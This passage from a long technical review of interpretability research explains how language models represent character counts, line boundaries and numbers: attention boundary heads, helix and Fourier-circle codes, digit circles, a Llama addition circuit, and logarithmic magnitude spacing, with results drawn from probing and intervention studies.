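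The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rises to 0.97. Heads in the second layer also take the first layer's estimate as input, which helps them refine it. As the estimate sharpens from layer to layer, the ringing grows stronger. The wave model predicts this, since a narrower peak contains more of the high frequencies.

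### Comparing the count with the line width

To recognise the end of a line, the model has to compare the current character count with the line width. Haiku stores the width of each line at the newline token that ends it. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that attend to an earlier newline when the current line is almost full, and they call these boundary heads.

This comparison would be difficult if each number were a coefficient along a single direction. The attention score is a dot product, so it would be the count multiplied by the width. At a count of 45, the score would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 6,750 for a width of 150, although only the first line is nearly full. The score should be highest when the two numbers are close, but their product keeps growing as the width increases.

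On a curve made of waves, the dot product peaks when two positions match, as the table above shows. A head can add an offset by rotating one of the vectors first. In the five-dimensional example, the matrix that rotates the slower wave by 12 degrees and the faster wave by 24 degrees moves every count forward by exactly five. A query for 45 then matches best with a key for 50, and a query for 95 with a key for 100, so the same head works for lines of any width.

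Haiku's boundary heads do something very similar. Gurnee and colleagues passed the probe vectors for character count through a head's query matrix and the probe vectors for line width through its key matrix. The two curves then lined up with a small offset, so each count was most similar to a slightly larger width. Ringing adds weaker matches at other distances, but softmax suppresses them.

Comparing two counts this way requires more than good resolution, because it needs a linear map that slides the curve along itself. The waves have such a map, but a generic curve with sharp bends, such as the one in the particle simulation, does not. A dot product can also find equal numbers on an arc, as in the layer-norm hash, but a fixed rotation there does not correspond to a fixed difference because the steps shrink along the arc.

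The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. Each head's output varies mainly along one direction, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, along which the values of characters remaining are roughly evenly spaced. Two components capture 92% of the variance in this space. Fewer dimensions are enough here because the model only needs to distinguish a few dozen values.

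### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, Haiku has an estimate of the characters remaining and a prediction of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90% of the model's depth for every combination of characters remaining and next-token length, with both ranging from 1 to 15. The two quantities varied in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature.

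This arrangement makes the decision easy for a linear read-out. If one axis is the number of characters remaining, r, and the other is the length of the next word, l, the line l = r separates words that fit from words that do not. A flat boundary of this kind, fitted to the averages, achieved an AUC of 0.91 on real data, meaning that it scored a token that should be a newline above one that should not in 91% of randomly chosen pairs. Some errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the right next word.

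Gurnee and colleagues did not explain the further step that multi-token words need. They also did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it adapts when the line width changes within a document.

### Interventions and illusions

Several interventions tested whether Haiku uses these representations. One removed the character-count subspace in a single early layer by setting its components to zero. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. The control removed a random subspace of the same size.

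In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the end of the aluminium prompt. In three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count from the activation and added the mean vector for another count. They did this at the last two tokens, keeping the count at the earlier token six characters lower to match the length of the word "called". The probability of a newline changed with the substituted count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the mean vectors was enough to produce this effect. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the newline prediction.

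These results are strong evidence that the subspaces encode the count that Haiku uses in this task. They do not show whether the count is encoded in direction or norm, because two mean vectors can differ in both.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings about the counting heads to construct inputs that mislead the model, and they compare these inputs to visual illusions. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string @@. In files that record changes to code, this string marks a place where a new count might sensibly begin. Inserting @@ into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one.

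To check whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt and remained the most likely token with most of the sequences. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly delimiters or related to code, such as >> and ||. Sequences that changed the heads' attention more also tended to reduce the newline's probability more. The illusions support the account of how Haiku measures the distance from a newline, but they would work the same way if the count had a different geometry.

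### What averages can hide

The curve consists of averages, so individual tokens may not lie close to it. Suppose that a model sorted tokens into ten separate clusters by count and often misplaced those near a border. Half the tokens with a count of 50 might be in a cluster centred on 45 and half in one centred on 55. Their mean would lie halfway between the clusters, where there are no tokens. As the proportion in each cluster shifted from count to count, the means would still trace a continuous path.

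In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) note that their own measurements also use an average for each value, and that a simple path of averages is necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to lie near a curve. The substitution experiments in Haiku do not settle whether individual tokens lie near the curve either, because they move a token by the difference between two averages and leave its own deviation from the mean unchanged.

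Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fitted a curve to individual tokens in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each token's activation into three dimensions and compared it with the point for its count on an ideal helix. The helix explained 69% of the variance, so individual tokens in that model largely follow the curve, but with considerable scatter.

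### Similar curves in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so attempts to repeat the study have used other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports measurements on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the layer in which a linear probe best predicted the character count, the probe's R² there, and the share of variance among the mean vectors that three principal components explained.

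| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Like Haiku, the better models have smooth, ordered curves and features that are active over limited ranges of counts. But their signal is weaker, peaks in later layers, and mostly fits into three dimensions instead of six. Under the wave model, they may use fewer dimensions because their counts are imprecise. On lines of 150 characters, an R² of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters, and high-frequency waves would add little to a count with that much error. The Haiku study also used 28 line widths, while the T-Tech study used only one.

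In three of the four models for which T-Tech fitted a rotation, the curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the chosen width of 150. This match may reflect the analysis more than the models, because principal component analysis of a smooth curve tends to return waves that fit the range of the data. Only a test with several widths could show whether the period is a property of the model.

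A linear probe's performance is a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of line breaks correctly and Pythia-160m 36%, although the probe performed slightly better on Pythia-160m. T-Tech's measurements are only correlational.

Todd and colleagues added causal tests in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main components of the count in layer 5 sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained small changes to the model's weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks. This cut the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

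However, the improved helix did not explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only its three coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. The training must have changed something else that matters for the task. The helix is a useful target for training and overlaps with a subspace that the model needs, but it does not fully describe how Llama-3.1-8B decides where to break a line.

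The clearest parallel to the boundary heads is a set of three attention heads in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, described in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). When the model was asked for a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word, these heads read the target length, and their combined output had the largest norm just before the end of the sentence. A larger output adds a larger component to the residual stream, so later layers can detect it as a change in direction.

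The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model prompts with several random strings of equal length. The keys for the length of an earlier string and the queries for the position in the current one lay on similar curves, again with ringing. In two of the three heads, each query was most similar to the key for the matching length, and in the third the match was somewhat offset. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of earlier strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the current string would end at about the shorter length. The study extends the finding to another company's model, but it is not an independent replication, because two of its three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

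Large counts may be harder to tell apart even on such curves. Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that, in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the mean vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong. The closer spacing agrees with the wider ranges of Haiku's features for large counts, though the tasks differ.

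Representations of other ordered quantities resemble the character-count curve less. Bassi and Tomar studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and found that a single component explained more than 90% of the variance among the mean vectors for bracket nesting depth and for table column. These means therefore lie almost on a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve needs six dimensions, although Bassi and Tomar regard their result as a replication of the Haiku one. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 also pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly separate, so much of the variation along that line may just reflect whether text is inside or outside brackets.

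The means for indentation in program code needed two or three components. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads strongly rearranged these means while preserving their order, as the boundary heads do, but the effect was much weaker in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the models represent the order of magnitude of numbers written in text, such as tens, hundreds or thousands. Those means needed four or five components and showed no clear progression from small to large.

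## Numbers as positions on circles

Language models must also represent numbers written in a text, such as 17 or 375. Their vectors for these numbers contain waves, like the rippled curve for character counts, but these waves repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, matching the decimal system. Each period places the number on a circle, which makes this a circular code. Researchers call its coordinates Fourier features, after the method of writing a function as a sum of sine and cosine waves.

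### A code with constant norm

For a period T, the circular code stores the number n as two coordinates:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Adding 1 to a number moves its point 360/T degrees around the circle, so the point returns to where it started after T steps. With T = 10, the number 17 sits at 252 degrees, the same place as 7 and 27, so this circle encodes only the last digit.

The squares of the two coordinates always sum to 1, so the vector has norm 1 for every n, and a vector made of k such circles has norm √k. RMSNorm therefore divides the vectors for 3 and for 3 million by the same amount. Other content in the residual stream can still change the norm, but if it is perpendicular to the plane of the circle, RMSNorm rescales both coordinates equally and the angle stays the same. The circular code also needs no separate reference direction. As on an arc, a classification read-out can give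 the correct digit the highest score at any scale.

Adding a number is a rotation. If n has angle α and m has angle β, the coordinates of n + m are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 17 is at 252 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding these angles gives 576 degrees, or 216 after removing a full turn. This is the position of 6, the last digit of 26. No carrying is needed because the next position after 9 is 0.

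For a fixed m, the same rotation matrix works for every n. If both numbers vary, the formulas multiply coordinates of one by coordinates of the other, which no linear map can do. Adding the two vectors in the residual stream gives a vector that points at the average of the two angles, here 288 degrees, and has norm 1.62. Normalisation removes the norm, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. Doubling the average angle gives the sum of the two angles, 576 degrees, but doubling an angle is also nonlinear.

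### Why one circle is not enough

A circle with period 100 gives each whole number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. On circles with shorter periods, neighbours are farther apart but positions repeat sooner. The table shows the same sum on four circles.

| Period | Turn per unit | Angle of 17 | Angle of 9 | Angle of the sum | What the sum's angle encodes |
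|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 288° | 72° | remainder 1 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 324° | 216° | last digit 6 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 61.2° | 32.4° | 93.6° | 26 |

If number vectors contain all four circles at equal radius, the vectors for 26 and 27 are 74 degrees apart. Those for 26 and 36 are only 18 degrees apart, because they differ only on the period-100 circle. A model that uses this code should therefore confuse numbers that differ by exactly ten more often than numbers that differ by one. The smallest angle between any two numbers from 0 to 99 is also 18 degrees, compared with about 0.6 degrees on the best possible arc, although an arc uses two dimensions and these circles use seven.

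### Periodic components in addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such periods in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they fine-tuned to add two numbers of up to 260. It got 99.7% of held-out sums right. To see what each sublayer contributed, they passed its output through the model's final output matrix, which gives a score to every possible answer. For 15 + 93, one feed-forward layer raised the scores of all even numbers, while most others raised those of numbers near 108. Across the test set, the scores contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The feed-forward layers also produced strong waves with much longer periods.

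They then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about ten or less). The table gives the model's accuracy after each filter.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. The long waves therefore give the answer's approximate size, and the short waves give its exact position, much as in the table of angles.

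The filters act on periodic components of the scores for possible answers. The results show that the predictions depend on these components, but they don't show what shape the vectors for the input numbers form.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted that shape directly. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

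h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix C. The first entry moves the vector along a straight line and the others move it around circles, so they call the shape a generalised helix.

The linear part makes the norm vary with a. If the circles together have norm R and the linear part adds a length c per unit of a, at right angles to the circles, the norm is √(R² + c²a²). After normalisation, the linear part becomes an arc encoding with the circles as its reference component, and the circles shrink as a grows. If the linear part at a = 99 is as long as the circles together, each circle shrinks to 71% of its original radius. The angles on the circles stay the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with longer periods tend to be larger. They did not compare the circles' size with that of the linear part, so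 their results don't show how much the norm varies in practice.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran a prompt such as a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted vector for a different number, a, and measured how much the score for a + b rose. The table compares GPT-J's best results for several fits with the effect of inserting the real activation. The principal-component fit uses the first nine components, and the polynomial fit uses powers of a up to the ninth.

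| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the circles alone recover 82% of the full effect, and the linear part adds only a little. The period-100 sine wave overlaps with the line and may partly replace it. For division and multiplication, a smooth polynomial does about as well as the circles, and the principal components do better than either. The helix therefore describes what GPT-J uses to add well, but it doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

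The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit. When they fitted a helix to the same numbers in random order, it had no effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten, which fits the code well.

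### Circles for digits

A model could also represent each decimal digit as one of ten positions on its own circle, so that 375 would be three points, one each for 3, 7 and 5. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes for these circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for base-5 digits did so 67% and 72% of the time, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%. Probes for a single circle representing the whole value were right less than 1% of the time.

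Digit circles and Fourier features are hard to tell apart with a probe. The last-digit circle is identical to the period-10 Fourier feature. The tens-digit circle stays in one position from 70 to 79, while the period-100 circle turns 3.6 degrees with every unit. Even so, the period-100 circle accounts for about 97% of the variance of the tens-digit circle. The two differ most at borders such as the step from 79 to 80, where the tens-digit circle jumps 36 degrees.

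Levy and Geva tested the digit circles on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3 of Llama, they moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 this way should turn it into a 2, so that the model answers 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases when they changed the tens digit and 15% when they changed either of the other two, and about half of all answers were close to it. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have a causal role, but because the success rate is low, the model may also hold other copies of the number, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

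Llama's behaviour also fits a digit-by-digit encoding better than positions on a line. When two numbers differed in a single digit, the model picked the larger one 94% of the time if the units differed and 92% if the hundreds did. If the model compared positions on a line, a difference of 100 or more should be much easier to detect than a difference of less than 10.

The waves are similar across model families. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 models, and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They also designed a probe that gives each candidate number r from 0 to 999 the score

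Σⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼ r + φⱼ) · (Wh)ⱼ

and picks the highest. Here h is the activation, W is a learned matrix, and each wave has its own learned amplitude a, frequency f and phase φ. In natural text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, this probe identified most held-out numbers correctly in nearly every layer of six models, often with more than 90% accuracy. It did worse mainly in the first and last layers.

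The probe can choose its frequencies freely, so this accuracy is stronger evidence for a code made of waves than for any particular small set of circles. Štefánik and colleagues add some causal evidence, reporting that making a model's representations more sinusoidal can reduce its arithmetic errors.

### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model calculates with these circles. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and hours. For the August question, Llama adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not turn a circle of twelve months, even though Engels and colleagues had changed models' answers by moving the hidden state along such circles.

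Feucht and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months at the tokens that name them. At the last token, where the model combines the two inputs, the sum appears in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the resulting day or month until layers 22 to 25. The circles that match the calendar seem to represent the question and the answer, while the calculation in between uses decimal circles.

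Swapping activations supports this. Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find a small subspace that contains the sum, then copied its contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. The model answered February, and across sums it gave the matching month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the swap. When they copied from month questions into additions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year.

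In the feed-forward part of layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total there, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that sublayer to zero cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and adds a vector to the circle with the same period.

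Llama's feed-forward neurons each multiply two linear readings of the input, the kind of operation needed to add angles. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from the first reading and the other from the second. In one neuron with period 5, for example, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Together, the neurons for each period produce a vector that points at the angle of the sum.

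Two of the neurons handle parity. Without them, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This matches the period-2 circle's role in separating adjacent numbers. Todd and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the model with the original and found that fine-tuning can also sharpen the existing circles in this layer.

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly by fitting probes on ordinary sums and using them to set the angles in the other tasks. For example, "What is four months after March?" has the sum 7, so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers shifted towards the chosen targets in all the tasks, but only with circles ten times their natural radius. Goodfire, a company whose researchers took part in the work, discusses this in a post for general readers, *A Geometric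 Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. In a footnote, the company concedes that circles many times their natural size leave the account "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later computation.

Normalisation makes such large interventions harder to interpret. Suppose the circles have a combined norm of 3 and everything else in the vector has a norm of 10. After normalisation, the other content makes up 96% of the vector's norm. Making the circles ten times larger reduces this to 32%, so the intervention also weakens any second copy of the sum that later layers might read. This can't explain why the answers moved to the chosen target, but it may explain why the steering worked only at this size. The swaps of the learned subspace avoid the problem because they used natural activations, but they don't show that the subspace contains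 only circles.

### Does normalisation produce the circles?

A constant norm is an advantage in a normalised network, but periodic structure also appears without normalisation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers and state-space models. They found the same peaks in GloVe and FastText, two older methods for learning word vectors that have no normalisation layers, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

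The word frequencies also show why peaks alone are weak evidence of a circular code. If multiples of ten are more common than their neighbours, the frequencies will have a peak at period 10, even though a number ending in 3 can't be distinguished from one ending in 7 by its frequency. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder. They prove that recovery requires a peak, but that a peak doesn't guarantee it, because differences between numbers with the same remainder can obscure the periodic signal.

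The models have about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, using two optimisers, Muon and AdamW. The table gives the probe's score for remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent network) | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space model) | 76.7 | 80.1 |
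| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe failed. Standard LSTMs lack both normalisation layers and residual connections, so either absence could explain the failure, but adding residual connections allowed the LSTM to learn decodable remainders. Word2vec, an older embedding method, scored 29.3, and a table of co-occurrence statistics scored 27.1. Some decodable periodic structure can therefore arise without normalisation, although normalisation may still strengthen it.

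The helix is another reason to doubt that the pressure to keep the norm constant shaped the whole representation, because the helix's linear part makes the norm vary with the number.

Even without normalisation, a network would have a reason to use circles, because a small error in position on a line can change the number it represents. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Levy and Geva argue similarly that a 1% error on a line can turn 120 into 121, while a 1% error in each digit would leave every digit unchanged.

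### Digits, tokens and modular sums

Noise may explain why circles are useful, but not why their periods are 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues looked for the cause by altering the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped number sequences between texts, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the transformer's score for period 10 fell from 85.4 to 28.8. With at most one number in each training sequence, the score was 45.0. Models therefore learn decodable remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

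The models learn the remainders that matter in decimal notation. Decoding accuracy for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in every version of the text. Fu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on addition in other bases. Remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 could be decoded from the models trained in base 15, but none could be decoded from those trained in base 16. Their explanation is that addition modulo 15 splits into independent problems modulo 3 and 5, just as addition modulo 10 splits into problems modulo 2 and 5, but addition modulo 16 does not split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime.

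Tokenisation matters too, because it determines whether addition wraps around. If a long number consists of three-digit tokens, each token of the answer equals the sum of two input tokens plus any carry, modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 leaves 300 in one token and carries 1 to the next. Models trained only on such sums learned nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the representations depended on the optimiser and the random seed.

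This agrees with an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on single-token sums reached 94.4% accuracy without developing Fourier features, and it often missed by one. Pretrained embeddings made exact addition easier to learn. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when given fixed embeddings from a model trained on ordinary text.

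Tokenisation cannot be the whole explanation either. Levy and Geva recovered decimal digits with nearly equal accuracy from Llama 3 8B, which uses a single token for numbers up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which uses a token for each digit. Both models seem to learn the encoding from numbers written in decimal, and multi-token arithmetic seems to be a second way to learn it.

### FoNE

Designers can also build circles into a model's input. FoNE, a number embedding from the group behind the GPT-2-XL experiments, gives every number a single token and adds sine and cosine waves for different powers of ten to its vector. To decode each digit of the model's output, FoNE finds which digit from 0 to 9 best matches the corresponding circle. Kreitner and colleagues note that these waves have a constant norm, unlike xVal's scaled embedding.

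Their objections to xVal's range and precision do not apply to FoNE, which they accept as accurate in low-precision formats and tolerant of noise. They object instead to how FoNE handles multiplication. When two numbers are added, each circle of the sum depends only on the same circle of the two inputs. In the multiplication 13 × 17 = 221, however, the tens digit comes from 1 × 7 + 3 × 1 plus the 2 carried from 3 × 7, so it depends on both digits of both numbers.

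Their general argument relies on the limited precision of each component. If a component can take P distinguishable states and there are N possible numbers, calculating the product's position on any one circle requires at least log N / log P components of each factor. With a million numbers and 100 states, that is three components. They also argue that multiplying the two numbers is equivalent to multiplying two polynomials, which is much harder to learn than a rotation. The code still contains all the information about both factors, so the difficulty comes from the calculation rather than from what normalisation removes.

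A trained model's multiplication errors may show which circles it handles best. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A model would produce this pattern if its period-2 circle were reliable and its longer-period circles were less so. But Bolton and colleagues did not examine activations, and the wrong digits from Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B had the correct parity no more often than chance.

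## Directions that track how large a number is

Circular codes give the exact digits of a number, but many questions, such as which of two cities has more people, require only approximate sizes. The simplest code for size is a single direction along which the coefficient rises with the number. The linear part of the number helix is one example.

Numbers that lie along a straight line in activation space need not be evenly spaced on it. The step from 100 to 200 could be ten times as long as the step from 10 to 20, as on a ruler, or the same length, as on a logarithmic scale. In studies of number codes, "linear" often means only that a linear map can recover the number from the activations.

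### Probing for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers in addition questions. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability. The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. The probes' predictions correlated very strongly with the logarithm at every layer, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Because the target was logarithmic, the results support, if anything, a logarithmic code along a line.

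High correlations are also easy to reach over such a wide range. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has could reach an R² of about 0.99 on these questions, even though its predictions would typically be off by a factor of 1.8. In the first block of Llama 2 7B, the predictions did cluster by number of digits. They were much more precise in the middle layers, but at every layer, fewer than half were within 1% of the true number.

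*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) extended this work to scientific notation and real text. In Mistral 7B, one probe trained on both ordinary decimals and numbers such as 5.7 × 10² had a median error of 2.3% on synthetic questions. On scientific papers, the best probe had a median error of 19% and an R² of 0.51.

A probe trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56, and a probe trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. So although there is a direction that works for both notations, training on one notation does not find it. Many different directions can fit a narrow set of prompts.

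### Logarithmic spacing

People and many animals compare quantities by ratio. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference they can detect is a fixed proportion of the quantity, called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 dots from 10, or 120 from 100. These two pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale, because 12/10 equals 120/100. A system that represents quantities on a logarithmic scale, with the same amount of noise everywhere, would therefore follow Weber's law.

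AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this spacing in six models. They took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten, found the direction along which the activations varied most, and measured how the distance between neighbouring groups changed. The growth factor in the table is the ratio of each distance to the previous one. It would be 10 for evenly spaced numbers and 1 for logarithmic spacing, and a value below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. The rank correlations measure how well the order of the numbers along the direction matched their true order, with 1 as a perfect match.

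| Model | Growth factor | Rank correlation for numbers | Rank correlation for letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

All six models compress large numbers, but only Mistral's compression is close to exactly logarithmic. Llama 3.1 8B orders numbers too poorly for its growth factor to mean much.

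The letter strings are a control for length. A number's digit count grows roughly with its logarithm, so a direction that tracked only string length would look like a logarithmic number line. In Pythia and Mistral, random letter strings lined up by length almost as well as numbers did. But the main direction in these two models explained about twice as much variance for numbers as for letters, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

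The measured spacing also depends on the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which finds directions that predict a chosen target, here the number itself. With this method, Mistral's growth factor rose from 1.05 to 14.9, with a large margin of error. As with character counts, a probe's good fit is weak evidence of how the model itself spaces numbers, and this also applies to probes trained on logarithms.

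Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, avoided this problem by measuring distances between complete activation vectors. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences and averaged the vectors for each number. It then compared the distance between every pair of averages with the difference between the two numbers or between their logarithms. In the second half of the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, the difference between logarithms always fit better. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14% to 32% for the difference between the numbers themselves. Llama 3 stores all but one of these numbers as a single token, so token count can't explain the result in that model.

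Cacioli found the same pattern with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The compression is therefore in the vectors' directions, and RMSNorm without its gain would leave these distances unchanged.

These results are compatible with circular codes. Sixteen of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which all sit at the same point on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the test could hardly detect those circles. Cacioli also cautions that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar correlations.

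The near-logarithmic spacing may come from how often different numbers appear in text. Cacioli found that, among about six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. Theories of efficient coding predict near-logarithmic spacing for such data, because it gives more room to common values. But Cacioli did not change the training data to see whether the spacing changed too.

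Logarithmic spacing also doesn't guarantee behaviour that follows Weber's law. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, though the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral had the same kind of geometry, but its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53, and its answers depended more on the absolute difference.

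### Does the spread grow with the number?

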